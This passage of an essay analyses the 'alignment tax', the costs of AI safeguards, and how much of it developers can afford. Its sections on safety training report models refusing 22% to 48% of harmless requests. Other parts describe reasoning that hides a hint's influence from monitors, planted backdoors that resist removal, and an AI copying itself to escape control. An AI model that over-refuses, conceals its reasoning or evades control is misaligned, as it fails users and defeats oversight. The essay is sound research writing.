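None of these experiments measured staff time or delay. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That figure includes staff, but it is rough and describes an early system. More recently, OpenAI has promised to report how easily other systems can monitor its models' reasoning in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Those results will show how well a safeguard works, but not how much overhead it adds.

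### Running costs

Anthropic has published the clearest figures for a safeguard in commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes AI filters that read users' messages and the replies of the company's model, Claude, and block help with dangerous weapons. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computing than running it without them. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

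Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for a later version at about 1%. Most of the saving came from checking most conversations with only a small probe, which uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. Only the exchanges it flags go to classifiers that need more computing. If, for example, the probe added 0.1% to the computing for every exchange and flagged 2.5% of them for a full check that added 35%, the total overhead would be just under 1%.

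*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the later version, reports a 40-fold reduction in overhead, but a drop from 23.7% to 1% is a 24-fold reduction. The figures differ because the 40-fold reduction is measured from an intermediate design that read each question and answer together and needed 50% more computing. If that means 50% more than the original filters, the intermediate design's overhead was about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%.

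The 1% figure is also specific to one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. As models grow, the overhead will stay small only if the classifiers don't have to grow faster than the models and the probe doesn't have to flag a larger share of exchanges.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable, so that a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour, also adds overhead each time the model runs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models whose pretraining compute spans a factor of 100. A small model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more compute for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer who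 uses a given amount of extra compute to switch to the small model gets more readable reasoning, but slightly worse answers than the large model would give if it used that compute to reason for longer.

The article shows compute multipliers for a few examples on a graph but gives no overall percentage. It also leaves out the extra time users wait and the compute needed to run the monitor, which works better when it is a larger model or reasons for longer. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

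Models can reason more briefly and remain almost as easy to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained to shorten their reasoning. One test scored, from 0 to 1, how well a monitor could tell that a model had changed its answer to please the user. No model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some wrote up to 70% less. Keeping the full-length reasoning could therefore mean generating more than three times as much text for little benefit on this test.

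Monitorability fell in other cases, mostly where training had shortened the reasoning the most. On one medical question, for example, a hint influenced both the original model and the version with shorter reasoning. The original cited the hint as its reason, while the other version gave a clinical argument for the same answer without mentioning the hint.

### Lost performance

Even short safety training can badly damage a model's capabilities. Huang and colleagues tested their main model on mathematics and science questions before and after 10 or 15 minutes of safety training. They also used an automated judge to count harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests.

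| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Safety training with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model both more capable and more dangerous. Training on refusals with short reasoning then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before the reasoning training. Training on examples with long reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

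These losses are hard to compare because the resulting models aren't equally safe. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1 point on the science questions after training with long reasoning, but its rate of harmful answers fell just from 51% to 42%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer. To compare the overheads of two methods, researchers would first have to bring both models to the same level of safety.

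OpenAI repaired most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into its last training stage. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly protects reasoning by training on safety, mathematics and coding together. At each step, the method calculates one change to the model's parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. For example, if the safety change for two parameters is (3, −1) and reasoning improves when the second parameter increases, the method uses (3, 0). This prevents direct conflicts only when the steps are small, so Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss that can build up over many steps.

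With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. But the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, an overhead that those five tests did not measure. It refused 22% of such requests on average, compared with 5% before safety training, even though Sun and colleagues had added training to reduce these refusals. Without that addition, it refused 48%.

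Alignment training can also make a model's answers less varied, which accuracy tests don't measure. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked the pretrained and final chat versions of Qwen3-14B the same questions ten times each. All ten answers were essentially the same for 1% of questions with the pretrained version and 28.5% with the chat version. A common way to judge a model's confidence is to check whether its repeated answers agree, but this check can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the answers always agree.

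The size of this loss depends on the training recipe. In another family of models, the share of questions with ten matching answers rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4% after training on preferences between answers. With a third recipe, it ended at only 0.5%. The measured loss also depends on how Liu decided that two answers matched. On a larger set of questions, the share with ten matching answers was 40% by one method and 79% by another.

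*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) examines how steering a model towards or away from one value affects its other values. Chen and Shen used example prompts to steer four models on values such as security and pleasure-seeking, then measured how strongly the resulting shifts in ten values were linked. The average strength of these links was between 0.09 and 0.15 in every case, even though the steering worked far better on some models than on others. It reduced pleasure-seeking by 0.83 in one of Google's Gemini models and by only 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, but the links had an average strength of 0.13 in both. Chen and Shen count every linked shift as a tax, including welcome ones, because it makes the effects of alignment harder to control. Their measure can't be converted into computing or money, so it can't be added to the other overheads.

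### When the tax is negative

Some models score better after alignment training than before it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an early experiment in which RLHF lowered the standard test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues had earlier found only that their long introductory prompt did large models little harm.

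Sun and colleagues also report gains. They compared their method with several others on three model sizes. The table shows how many points each method added to or subtracted from the average score on the five capability tests.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
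| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

The gains from training with SAVeR² are too small to mean much. One of the five tests is a mathematics contest with 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points. The 14-billion-parameter model answered one more contest question correctly after the training. Without that answer, its average would have fallen by 0.2 points instead of rising by 0.5.

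The comparison also favors SAVeR² because the method includes practice in mathematics and coding that the original model did not receive. A developer with no interest in safety could have given the model the same practice and might have gained more. As with InstructGPT, the alignment tax may therefore be negative only because the baseline is weak. But for a company deciding whether to use a method at all, the comparison with the model it already has may matter more.

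### Overhead across model sizes

The capability losses in the table show no common trend with model size. Alpha-Align's loss grew from 2 points to 9, while the losses from PPO and GRPO rose and then fell. Three sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, and the methods didn't bring every model to the same level of safety. Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to a 671-billion-parameter model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3, but they didn't report results for the other four capability tests at that size.

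Canale measured growth more directly, by fixing a safety target and asking how much corrective training each model needed to reach it. If the computing required grows as Nᵅ, where N is the number of parameters, and pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, the overhead grows as

Nᵅ⁻¹.

It vanishes if α is below 1, stays a constant factor if α is 1, and grows without limit if α is above 1.

Canale first reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of models all pretrained on the same amount of text. Other researchers had turned eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, into spam filters and trained them to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The computing needed to cut the success rate of such inputs to 10% grew as N⁰·⁶⁰, where N is the number of parameters (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent). As a share of pretraining compute, this computing fell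 from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Some of this fall may come from the training recipe, which changed with size. With a weaker recipe, no model reached the 10% target.

In a second experiment, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for every size, but ran the backdoor tests only on models with up to 14 billion. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was an abusive reply that Canale had planted.

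| Fault to correct | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user's views | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | 1.01 | Very wide |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | No estimate | – |

An α of 0.48 means overhead falls by about 70% with each tenfold increase in model size. If the trend in these figures continued, correcting false answers and risky stated wishes would meet Christiano's sublinear standard. The evidence for the other faults is compatible with constant overhead.

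The favourable trends may not continue. Large models gave few false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own rate of false answers, α rose to 0.57. Growth also became faster towards the top of the range. For stated wishes, the estimated α at 72 billion parameters was 0.99, which would mean that the overhead had stopped falling.

Canale proves that this happens when a total combines several overheads that grow at different rates. Suppose that, for a model with N billion parameters, correcting one fault takes 10 × √N units and correcting another takes 0.1 × N¹·⁵. The total is 10.1 units for a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 for one with 100 billion, which suggests that it grows as about N⁰·⁶⁵. Extending that trend to 10 trillion parameters predicts about 4,000 units, but the actual total would be 101,000, because the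 second correction's share of the total rises from about 1% at 1 billion parameters to about 99% at 10 trillion.

The choice of baseline can also make an overhead look smaller. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing usually increase the training text along with the number of parameters, N, so pretraining compute grows roughly as N². A correction whose compute grows in proportion to N (α = 1) would then add an overhead that shrinks as 1/N, whereas the overhead would stay constant if every model read the same amount of text.

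Canale counted only the computing for corrective training. That leaves out testing, which took 45% to 71% of total chip time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the work of finding the faults. The backdoor tests suggest how much finding the faults could matter. Training that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every model size with 128 to 256 examples, but without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models.

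## How much overhead can developers afford?

A company with a year's lead over its rivals can tolerate much more overhead than one with a week's lead. The limit also depends on how fast AI is advancing, how easily customers can switch, and whether rivals must accept the same overhead. A constant-factor overhead is much easier to tolerate if it causes a one-time delay than if it slows growth.

### Overhead as delay

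Suppose two developers have the same budget and methods, but one needs k times as many resources to build an equally capable system. That developer can match the other's system once its budget has grown k-fold. If the effective compute available for training grows by a factor of g a year, the delay is

ln k / ln g years.

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Multiplying these figures puts g, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, at about 15. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New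 global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of new AI chips rises 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew only that fast, g would be 7.5. A round figure of 10 lies between these two values.

| Factor k | Overhead | Delay at g = 7.5 | Delay at g = 10 | Delay at g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 17 days | 15 days | 13 days |
| 2 | 100% | 4.1 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |
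| 10 | 900% | 13.7 months | 12 months | 10.2 months |
| 100 | 9,900% | 2.3 years | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 99,900% | 3.4 years | 3 years | 2.6 years |

At g = 10, the 100% tax that ARC hopes for would therefore delay a developer by less than four months. If explaining a model took a thousand times as much computing as training it, which ARC's conjecture also allows, the delay would be about three years.

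If alignment multiplies costs by a constant factor, a developer whose budget grows steadily stays behind by a fixed amount of time, but if the factor grows with the size of the system, the developer falls further and further behind. Suppose the factor is C⁰·¹, where C is the baseline's cost as a multiple of today's, and the developer's budget grows by a factor of g each year. After 11 years, the budget has grown by a factor of g¹¹, which pays for a baseline of g¹⁰, because g¹⁰ × (g¹⁰)⁰·¹ = g¹¹. The developer is then one year behind, and after 22 years it is two years behind. If alignment squared the cost, the developer would be five years behind after ten years. The lags in both examples are the same for any value of g.

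The formula assumes that effective compute alone determines capability, that both developers learn of new algorithms at the same time, and that g stays constant. One complication, discussed by Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer that diverts compute from training to alignment gains less from such techniques, so it falls further behind than the formula predicts.

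Catching up may also be faster than the formula predicts, since matching a capability that somebody has already reached often takes less compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the compute needed to do so falls much faster than threefold a year. If the figure in its title is right and computing still grows fivefold a year, a factor of 10 in overhead delays a developer by about five months instead of a year. But one commenter who thought threefold too low still considered some estimates of 16-fold to 26-fold too high.

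AI systems are also speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If everyone's progress doubled in speed, g would rise from 10 to 100 and every delay would halve. But a developer with weaker AI systems, or one that restricts their use in research for safety reasons, would get less of this help and fall further and further behind its rivals, even if its overhead factor stayed constant.

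### Spending a lead

By the same formula, a developer with a lead of L years can absorb a factor of up to gᴸ before a rival catches up. At g = 10, a one-month lead allows a factor of 1.2, a six-month lead allows 3.2, and a one-year lead allows 10.

Available estimates of leads compare groups of developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Either lead would allow an overhead factor of about 3 to 4. A leading company's advantage over its closest rival may be much smaller, and if the company uses all of it on one safeguard, it has none left for the next.

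The overhead that developers need to accept may also change as AI advances. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt described how this overhead, or safety tax, rises and falls, and he later applied the idea to AI. He expects the tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe to be low at first, because systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. He also expects it to be fairly low once developers have learned to build very advanced systems that are safe by design. He thinks it will peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, though he isn't very confident about this.

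He thinks this middle period is also when AI is most likely to automate capabilities research much faster than safety research, partly because progress in capabilities may be easier to measure. That would make the peak worse. AI could raise or lower the required tax, depending on whether it speeds up capabilities or safety first. It might also help companies and governments coordinate. Most other dangerous technologies don't change how well people can do safety research or negotiate.

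For a developer trying to stay ahead, peak overhead matters more than average overhead. Suppose the required overhead is a factor of 1.1 for most of AI's development but 10 for a short period. At g = 10, a developer with a six-month lead would easily stay ahead under the ordinary overhead but would fall six months behind during the peak. Coordination would need to last only through the peak to prevent this. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends starting the political work now, before the overhead is high, and speeding up uses of AI that help with safety and coordination.

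### Overhead as slower growth

The delay formula assumes that both developers' budgets grow at the same rate. If developers instead grow their budgets by reinvesting what their AI systems earn, an overhead lowers their growth rate, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Christiano describes the same effect in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. If unsafe systems are more efficient, the resources invested in them compound faster, and people gradually lose influence.

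Suppose safe and unsafe projects start with equal resources, and the unsafe ones grow by 30% a year. If safety reduces returns by a tenth, the safe projects grow by 27% a year. After 20 years, the unsafe projects have grown 190-fold and the safe ones 119-fold, so the safe projects' share of the total has fallen from 50% to 38.5%. The table also shows what happens if safety reduces returns by half or by nine-tenths.

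| Annual growth of safe projects | Share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 44% | 38.5% | 24% |
| 15% | 23% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |

A constant loss of efficiency keeps reducing the safe side's share, but a small loss takes decades to matter. Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap and was unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He estimated that in today's economy, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply an investor's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the usual returns on capital. In an exchange with Wei Dai, he added that people could wait out a 1% gap. If malicious projects started with 10% of the world's resources, they would have only about 11% after the economy had grown a thousandfold, and AI technology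 would have changed beyond recognition by then.

This reasoning depends on an assumption that Christiano sets out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy and gain about as much. If people and their aligned AI systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Overhead can make the assumption fail, because people would need more resources than the unaligned AI to carry out an equivalent strategy.

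Users of an aligned AI system could lose ground even if the system had no overhead. Wei Dai argued that a system that defers to people will repeat their mistakes, while an unaligned system will not, and that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano replied that the system would pursue broad aims, such as gaining resources that its users could later direct as they wished, rather than follow narrow instructions such as "start a car company". He said it would know as much as an unaligned system about which resources were worth having. But he agreed that people might neglect the distant future or hand their resources to an unaligned system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

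### What customers will pay

Leike sets a stricter limit for products that compete directly. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he warns that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company whose product costs 10% more could lose many customers in the long run. Customers who use a language model through an API can easily switch to another company's model, so they are especially sensitive to price and quality.

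Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safeguards blocked some legitimate uses when it launched. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. As he acknowledges, the products differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the safeguards drove customers away.

Wei Dai made a similar point about Christiano's 1% gap. A 1% advantage in productivity can bring far more than 1% extra profit, because the best supplier may make a profit while the second best makes a loss. AI makes this worse, since companies can run unlimited copies of the best system and have little reason to hire one that is 99% as efficient. Christiano answered that a project can exploit such a small advantage only by trading widely with others, which makes it easier to regulate than one that works in secret.

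The same 10% overhead can therefore be manageable for society but ruinous for a company. Leike's warning applies to markets where nobody enforces a common standard. If a standard is enforced, every company bears the overhead, and customers can't avoid it by switching to a competitor.

### Taxes, subsidies and shared rules

Christiano suggested several ways to close a small gap. Governments could require every project to have a minimum amount of human involvement, or pay for oversight out of taxes so that it cost developers nothing. They could also tax all projects lightly and spend the money to favour the safe ones. In the example with 30% and 27% growth, a 5% tax on everyone's returns would be enough at the start, because both sides would grow by 28.5% if governments gave all the revenue to the safe projects. For the tenfold gap, with growth of 30% and 3%, the tax would have to be 45%.

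These measures work only if governments can tell which projects are safe. Wei Dai doubted that they could, because a project that progresses unusually fast may be cutting corners or may just be good at its work. Christiano thought that regulators didn't need to catch every violation, as long as evading the rules set a project back more than being unsafe helped it, which is fairly easy to ensure when the gain is 1%. He was sceptical that international coordination could stop people from using unsafe systems many times more efficient than safe ones.

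Subsidising computing for safety-conscious developers could also raise or lower the overall risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of computing affects the way competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, which analyses a model of this kind, finds cases where it is better to charge the most safety-conscious developer more for computing, because it responds by cutting performance more than safety. The result reverses under other assumptions about how quickly spending produces safety and performance.

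### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for a way for everyone to slow down together. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask for a slowdown itself.

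In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. At g = 10, this delay is equivalent to an overhead factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. The actual overhead would probably be lower, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

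Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, equivalent to an overhead of at most 9%. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, equivalent to an overhead of about 30%. Amodei said the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

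In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a critic of the AI race, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

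Other critics object to slowing down at all, or to who would set the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. This objection is reasonable for fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would add 0.5% to a budget of $10 billion but 50% to a budget of $100 million. The objection is less convincing for the waiting period, which mostly slows the leaders because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

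Voluntary coordination also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Companies could avoid this problem if a law required all of them to slow down.

A general slowdown helps more with some overheads than with others. Suppose a company has 3.2 times as much effective compute as its nearest rival, which is a six-month lead at g = 10. If everyone slowed to g = 3, the same advantage would be a lead of a little over a year. The company could still absorb only a 3.2-fold overhead in computing, but it would have about twice as long for work whose pace depends on people, such as testing a model or finding a better alignment method.

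### An international halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that slowing down isn't enough. They want the United States and China to lead an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. A halt by the United States alone would gain about six months, and a halt by both countries without global enforcement would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. At g = 10, these delays are equivalent to factors of about 3 and 100.

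The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the scale of many recent models, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because a limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a permitted run could achieve what once took nine times as much computing. A single invention can have a similar effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

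Under such an agreement, no developer could lawfully build the unaligned baseline at the frontier, so a safe method wouldn't need to compete with it. The burden would fall on society instead. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the US lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They consider these worth accepting because they see a serious chance of human extinction, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

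Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He and Scher and colleagues disagree partly about how much time alignment research needs. If it needs a few extra months per generation, a waiting period might provide them. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, and they would lift the restrictions only after the field had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

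## Should a proposal be rejected because it is not competitive?

Christiano uses competitiveness to filter research. He looks for methods whose overhead becomes negligible as AI systems grow, and he expects few research programmes to produce one. Others think some overhead is unavoidable, or that a method far too slow to run can still be worth studying.

### Guessing the cost

Christiano notes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building something else, such as a spreadsheet, so proposals should be judged by how much a developer gives up. His first reason for a strict standard is that people can usually tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive, but not how far an uncompetitive one falls short. For example, a proposal that forbids some training technique isn't competitive in general, because the best systems may turn out to need that technique. Its overhead could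 be anything from zero, if the technique proves useless, to prohibitively large, if it proves essential. Christiano thinks people who guess at the overhead tend to be too optimistic, and that a strict standard guards against this.

This is a good argument against proposals that restrict developers' choices. It is weaker when a proposal comes with an asymptotic bound, because researchers still have to guess the bound's constant factor. Suppose the overhead is K / √C, where C is the compute the baseline uses. The proposal meets Christiano's sublinear standard whatever K is, and its overhead drops below 10% once C exceeds 100 × K². If researchers know K only to within a factor of 1,000, they know this threshold only to within a factor of a million. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a factor of a million is six years of progress.

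The bound does make the guess easier to check. Researchers need to know only one constant, instead of predicting how overhead will grow on systems nobody has built, and they can measure that constant if the method runs on today's models. Anthropic measured a 23.7% overhead for its first classifiers and got a later version down to about 1%. Nobody can measure the constant for ARC's explanations of trained networks, because no algorithm for producing them exists yet, so researchers have to guess the constant instead of the growth in overhead.

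A strict filter could also have ruled out the classifiers. Nobody has shown that their overhead shrinks as models grow, so a researcher who insisted on a sublinear bound on overhead would have had no reason to keep working on the first version.

### The need for coordination

Christiano's second reason is that a developer who uses an uncompetitive method alone will fall behind, because the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk unless regulation prevents it. He thought such regulation was difficult to enforce even within one country, and that a country that held back its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. He accepted that society would give up some efficiency for alignment, and wanted research to keep that loss small because a larger loss makes agreement harder.

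This supports limiting the size of the overhead rather than its growth rate. A permanent 1% overhead fails the sublinear standard, even though Christiano himself thought people could wait out a gap that small. An overhead that starts at a factor of 100 and vanishes over several decades meets the standard, but developers would need an agreement for most of that time.

Verifiability, as well as overhead, affects whether an agreement holds. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 that the best alignment tax is the lowest one. A commenter objected that governments need safety measures whose use they can verify, and that the overhead for developers is secondary. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to audit a safety measure but still thought overhead mattered, since more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80% under the same enforcement. If he is right, a high-overhead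 method whose use anybody can verify might achieve about as much compliance as a low-overhead method whose use nobody can verify, but a filter based on overhead alone would keep only the low-overhead one.

### What failure can teach

Christiano also defends aiming for the standard even if it proves impossible to meet. He saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting it or nearly meeting it. If there is one, he wanted researchers to find it, because knowing exactly what is impossible would guide less ambitious research and help institutions prepare.

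Wei Dai doubted that anyone would find a clear, fundamental obstacle to efficient aligned systems. He argued that such systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so no fundamental law forbids them. They will probably take more time and money to build than unaligned systems, for many messy reasons. A proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

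The history of debate favours Christiano. In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found a specific obstacle, arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, and later researchers designed protocols to avoid it. But Barnes and Christiano found that obstacle by testing a particular method, whereas a long search that simply fails to produce a competitive proposal wouldn't reveal why it failed.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* models alignment as a group of agents, including people, who must roughly agree on a set of objectives with high probability. It proves that with enough agents or objectives, some overhead is unavoidable, however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. The proof measures overhead by the information the agents must exchange. If the numbers of agents and objectives stay the same while training budgets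 grow, that exchange could become a negligible share of the total, though not zero. If more capable systems have to serve more people and more purposes, the minimum overhead rises too.

Based on such results, Nayebi (2025) suggests in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that developers avoid any method that is inefficient even with ideally capable agents, since real agents will malfunction or refuse to cooperate. This rule is sensible where the inefficiency affects ordinary cases. Applied to worst cases, it would also have ruled out the simplex method, which businesses use because it is usually fast in practice, even though it can be very slow in the worst case.

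### Is some tax unavoidable?

Dai's main argument against the standard is that aligned systems will be more complex and therefore cost more. He contrasted an AI that has a human controller or a model of human values at its core with one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Each time developers improve the first, they risk losing its alignment.

The reply in the discussion that followed was that an aligned system may not need a full account of human values. It could protect a group of people, gather resources for them, and ask them later what to do. It would then need to understand only what it means to keep people safe and in control. Dai answered that the group would be an attractive target. Unlike people, an AI can copy itself, move between machines and check its copies against each other.

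A proposal fails the sublinear standard only if the overhead from its additional parts grows as fast as the system, so extra complexity alone doesn't show that it fails. Dai's point about repeated improvements is stronger than his point about complexity, because developers would incur that overhead again for every new version.

Byrnes argues that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable, and that researchers shouldn't discard a proposal just because it has one. His examples are:

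- testing a system for longer than its developers need to make it work well
- having people approve an AI's plans, which slows it down
- withholding money, computers or internet access
- making an AI follow laws and customs even when breaking them would be more effective

Christiano could accept all of this, since his standard doesn't require zero overhead. Testing might meet that standard if large systems needed about as much of it as small ones. Human approval probably wouldn't meet it if people had to review a fixed share of the plans made by an increasingly fast system.

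Byrnes would reject a proposal outright only if it fails both of two tests: whether a safe system could match an unsafe one's plans and ideas, given enough extra time, money and computing, and whether it could at least do better safety research than people can. This filter differs from Christiano's on microscope AI, in which people study a model's knowledge instead of letting it act. Microscope AI could never control a robot hand, so no budget would make it competitive in general. But Byrnes would not reject it if the knowledge people extracted were good enough to advance safety research.

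A filter can also take into account how much safety a safeguard adds for its overhead. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and will choose safeguards by how much safety each adds for the usefulness lost. Suppose a developer will accept up to 10% overhead. One safeguard adds 8% overhead and removes 40% of the risk, and another adds 1% and removes 2%. The second looks more competitive because it has less overhead, but the first removes more than twice as much risk per percentage point of overhead. Redwood Research also warns that developers don't necessarily choose safeguards this way.

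Yudkowsky forecasts that a careful project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. This applies to a team that doesn't deeply understand what it is building and so can't tell which part will fail. Engineers on the Space Shuttle didn't know that the rubber seals in its boosters would be the weak point, so to be safe they would have had to strengthen everything. He also thinks people underestimate the delay because they compare alignment with a hopeful vision of the future rather than with ordinary software projects, which usually run late.

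The forecast allows the overhead to approach zero as a share of project length, because the minimum delay it predicts never exceeds two years. Two years is 50% of a four-year project but only 10% of a twenty-year one. For a one-year project, the minimum delay is six months, which equals a factor of about 3.2 in effective compute if that grows tenfold a year, and few developers have that large a lead. Christiano's best reply is that alignment research done beforehand could give Yudkowsky's hurried team the understanding it lacks.

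### Solutions that nobody could run

A stricter objection is that the filter discards ideas researchers need before they can look for an efficient method. *Unbounded analysis* sets out Yudkowsky's case for first solving a problem as if computing power were unlimited.

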